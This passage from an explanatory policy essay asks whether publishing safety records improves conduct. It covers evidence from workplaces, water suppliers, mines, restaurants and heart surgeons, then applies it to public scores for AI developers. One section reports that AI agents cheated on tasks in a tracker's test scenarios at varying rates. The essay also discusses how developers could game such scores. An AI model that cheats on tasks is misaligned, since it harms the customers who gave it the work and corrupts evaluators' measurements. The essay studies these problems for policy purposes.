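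The evidence on injuries is weaker. Over three years, groups of neighbors just above the cutoff had 0.13 fewer inspections prompted by a serious accident, a drop of 47%. This estimate is too large to take literally, because crossing the cutoff added only about a quarter of a press release on average. Each release would have had to prevent about 0.5 accidents in groups that averaged fewer than 0.3. Injuries may well have fallen, but probably by less than the estimate implies.

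Workers seem to have been the most important readers. Workplaces improved only in areas with strong unions, even if their own staff were not unionized. Customers may also have mattered, since Starbucks stopped buying from a flavoring manufacturer a week after OSHA named it. OSHA's former director said company lawyers had told him that their clients feared a press release more than a fine.

Other kinds of violation fell at least as much as those the press release described. This makes it less likely that managers were reacting to a perceived OSHA crackdown on certain violations, because they would then have fixed mainly the kinds described.

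### Water reports and mine records

Since the late 1990s, American water suppliers have had to give their customers a yearly report on contaminants and violations. Suppliers serving at least 10,000 people must mail it. In *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, Bennear and Olmstead summarize their Massachusetts study, which compared these suppliers with smaller ones that only had to make the report available. Mailing the report reduced total violations by 30% to 44% and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

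A later national study, *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2022), also found that disclosure reduced health violations, which fell by about 33% and stayed lower for at least four years. Unlike the earlier study, it found that most of the effect came from having to publish a report at all, with less robust evidence that mailing the report added to it.

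It is unclear who put pressure on the suppliers. Customers can't change water companies, and they drink so little of the water they buy that switching to bottled water would hardly affect sales. Bennear and Olmstead first suspected political pressure. They doubted that suppliers had learned anything from the reports, since suppliers already had to report violations to the state. But in the national data, customers' incomes, race and politics made no difference to how suppliers responded. With Baker, they came to see a different explanation as the most likely one: suppliers learned from compiling the reports and improved their procedures. If so, a confidential report might have worked just as well.

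Suppliers also take their own water samples, so they can improve their record without making the water cleaner. Suppose a supplier violates the rules if more than 5% of its monthly samples contain bacteria. With 3 bad samples out of 40, the rate is 7.5%. If the supplier takes 20 more samples and all are clean, the rate falls to 5% and it is no longer in violation. *Sampling out* found evidence that Massachusetts suppliers took extra samples for this reason, and that they would otherwise have had significantly more violations.

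Baker and colleagues could not check for this nationally, because it would have meant collecting paper records from more than 46,000 suppliers. They did test for another trick, adding more disinfectant, and found no sign of it. The extra disinfectant kills bacteria but creates chemicals that may cause cancer.

Publicity affected mines even though the information was already public. The federal mine regulator had posted each mine's safety record on its website since 2000, but few people visited the site. After an accident killed 29 miners in West Virginia in April 2010, Congress required companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), mostly those with publicly traded shares, to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. Congress also required them to announce any imminent-danger order within four business days.

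Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners did not report to the SEC. Safety citations per hour of inspection fell by 11% relative to the other mines, and injuries fell by 13%. Miners' productivity also fell, and the extra labor cost about 0.9% of revenue.

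In this case, the readers were investors. Share prices fell by an average of 0.41% when companies announced an imminent danger order, and mutual funds sold shares, especially funds that promised socially responsible investment. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much when a danger order appeared in a financial filing as when it appeared only on the regulator's website.

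Public anger about the 2010 accident might have put more pressure on large, well-known companies than on others, even without the new reports. Christensen and colleagues tested this by looking at a 2006 safety law that followed two earlier accidents, and found that both groups of mines had responded to it in the same way. This makes public anger a less likely explanation but does not rule it out, because the 2010 accident was deadlier. The researchers also found no increase in the milder citations that companies did not have to disclose, which suggests that inspectors were not simply downgrading serious violations.

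### Restaurant grades and a salmonella outbreak

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants hygiene grade cards to display in their windows. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Restaurants with an A earned 5% more than those with a B, whereas hygiene scores had not affected revenue before the cards. Hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20%.

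In some cities, restaurants could choose whether to display the card, and hygiene there improved almost as much as where display was compulsory. Unraveling predicts this result, although owners may have expected the cards to become compulsory soon, as happened in most cities.

The finding on hospital admissions influenced policy far beyond Los Angeles. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) identified debates over grading, and supporters cited the finding in 61% of them. But with more years of data, the paper showed that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state shortly before grading began, and that cases were already falling when restaurants posted the first grades.

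The original study compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, including the north, which the outbreak did not reach. Ho and colleagues applied the same method to the other southern counties and found the same "effect", although none of those counties had changed its grading rules.

Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that hospital admissions in Los Angeles did fall compared with central and northern California. They accepted that the fall was not significant compared with the rest of southern California, but suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene there too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, thought this implausible. The region covers more than 55,000 square miles, and illness fell across it at the same time, before inspectors could have graded most of the restaurants in Los Angeles. The main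 source of the outbreak seems to have been one large egg ranch, and egg producers had since introduced testing, vaccination and pasteurization.

The critics have the stronger argument. They did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so diners still seem to have responded to the grades. But the Los Angeles data no longer show that fewer people fell ill.

Some newer evidence supports grades. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) reports that salmonella infections fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state after the city introduced grades. This also compares one city with a wider region, so a local change in the food supply could again be responsible.

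Higher scores don't prove that kitchens became cleaner either. Los Angeles inspectors score restaurants out of 100, but the window card shows only a letter, and an A starts at 90. Makofske notes in *Making the Violation Fit the Punishment?* that a suspicious number of restaurants scored exactly 90. Raising a score from 88 to 90 would hardly affect a restaurant's business if the card showed the number, but with letters those two points could be worth 5% of its revenue. Makofske concludes in *Mandatory disclosure, letter-grade systems, and corruption* (2020) that letter grades create strong incentives for this kind of manipulation.

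Ho and colleagues examined the Los Angeles study while planning a randomized trial of restaurant grades in Seattle. They found that hospital admissions for food poisoning vary so much by chance that a trial could easily miss even a 20% improvement. AI catastrophes would be far rarer than food poisoning, so nobody could measure directly whether publishing AI safety grades prevents them. Researchers would have to rely on violation counts or test scores, which developers may be able to improve without making their systems safer.

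### Surgeons who avoid sicker patients

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart surgery. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2002) used national data on elderly patients to compare these states with others. Patients and hospitals became better matched, but surgeons and hospitals became more selective about whom they treated. Overall, costs rose and patients' health got worse, especially among the sickest. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

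A surgeon's published death rate can fall even as more patients die. Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 healthier patients, of whom 2% die, and 20 sicker patients, of whom 10% die. The overall death rate is 3.6%. If the surgeon turns away ten of the sicker patients, the published rate falls to about 2.9%. But if a fifth of those ten die without surgery, that is two deaths instead of the one expected with surgery. Officials can adjust the rates for how sick the patients are, but a surgeon usually has information about a patient that the formula doesn't include.

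AI developers can choose their users too. If a public score counted harmful incidents per million uses, a developer could improve it by refusing to serve hospitals or people who defend computer networks. Some of those users might then turn to a less careful developer, and total harm could increase even as the first developer's score improved.

### Public scores for AI developers

Outside groups already grade AI developers publicly. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by academic researchers, gave companies an average score of 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024, and 40 in 2025, when the criteria changed. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The 2024 round is the clearest evidence that a developer index changed behavior. Participating companies disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of about 17 of the 100 items. But they were answering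 the researchers' questions about what they already did, and a company can raise its score without making any model safer.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies' safety practices for its AI Safety Index. Anthropic had the highest grade in December 2024, a C, and received a C+ a year later. OpenAI rose from a D+ to a C+ over the same period, and Meta from an F to a D. The institute revised its criteria between editions, and the companies had many other reasons to change their practices, so the grades can't show that the index caused any improvement.

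The security startup Gray Swan tests the models themselves. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, shows how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, one of the better results, and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, the worst. A single company-wide grade would have hidden that difference from customers choosing between the two.

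The tracker is too new to have changed anything, but publicity has a good chance of working. A cheating agent often harms the customer who gave it the task, and that customer can easily switch to another model. Developers can't raise their scores by publishing more documents, though if they learned which scenarios the tracker uses, they could train their models on similar ones.

### An experiment with good and bad AI systems

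In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested how well people use information about the quality of AI systems. The 330 participants each made 30 decisions, such as whether a photograph showed skin cancer or whether a hotel review was fake. For each one, they could decide themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15% of the time. Participants earned money for every correct decision.

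Some participants saw no information about the systems. Others saw an accuracy label. It was high for every good system, but also for the third of bad systems that had done well on a test despite being unreliable in practice. The last group saw both the accuracy label and a rating of the data behind each system, and that rating exposed all the bad ones.

The table shows how often an AI system would be right if participants chose at random among those that looked good. The researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own.

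| Share of bad systems | No information | Accuracy label | Accuracy and data quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 68% | 81% | Not tested |
| 60% | 45% | 65% | Not tested |
| 90% | 23% | 34% | 90% |

The accuracy label helped people choose better AI systems, but it didn't make them use AI more often. When 30% of systems were bad, participants with the label got about 1.2 more decisions right out of every ten than participants without it. When 60% were bad, they got 0.8 more right. When 90% were bad, the label made no significant difference. People in that market would have done better to ignore the AI systems, but they still handed over about a third of their decisions, with or without the label.

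Full information helped much more, adding about three correct decisions out of ten in the market where 90% of systems were bad. Participants could see which system was good but still handed over only 58% of their decisions. They got about five fewer decisions right out of 30 than if they had always used the good system. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible reasons.

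They also suggest that simple, enforceable disclosure rules may work better than complex, fully detailed reporting. In their only direct comparison, though, full information clearly beat the accuracy label. Full information meant just two ratings per system, which are far easier to read than a developer's safety report, so the experiment doesn't show how people would cope with a long technical document.

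The experiment also provides little evidence about developers' safety effort, because the simulated systems had a fixed quality and no developer could respond to customers' choices. When a participant picked a bad system, nobody else was harmed.

### When the harm falls on other people

Much of the possible harm from AI would fall on people who never bought the product. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer 5 and prevents harm worth 2 to its customers and 18 to everyone else. Customers who fully understand the safety report but care only about themselves will pay just 2 more for a system with the safeguard, so the developer leaves it out, even though it would prevent harm worth four times its cost. Publicity would be enough only if customers gave other people's losses at least a sixth of the weight they gave their own, or if somebody else put pressure on the developer.

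In two of the successful cases, most of the pressure probably came from unions and investors rather than customers. Unions could demand safer workplaces because their members worked there. Investors in mining companies sold shares even though they faced no danger underground. Some may have cared about the miners, while others may have expected fines and closures.

Employees and investors could play a similar role at AI developers. Skilled AI researchers are hard to replace, which may give them bargaining power like that which unions gave workers near a publicized workplace. A 0.41% fall in share price, the average for mine owners, would take about $4.1 billion off the value of a developer worth $1 trillion, or 4,100 times the maximum fine for one violation in California. Nobody knows whether investors in AI companies would react as strongly. They might welcome news of a dangerous capability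 if they took it as a sign of progress.

The source of the bad news also matters. OSHA and the mine regulator sent their own inspectors, so a bad report usually meant a company had broken a safety rule. Most bad news about AI models comes from developers' own tests, so punishing developers for it can discourage testing. An AI regulator could avoid this by naming only developers that its own or independent inspectors caught breaking a rule. SB 53 doesn't provide for such inspections.
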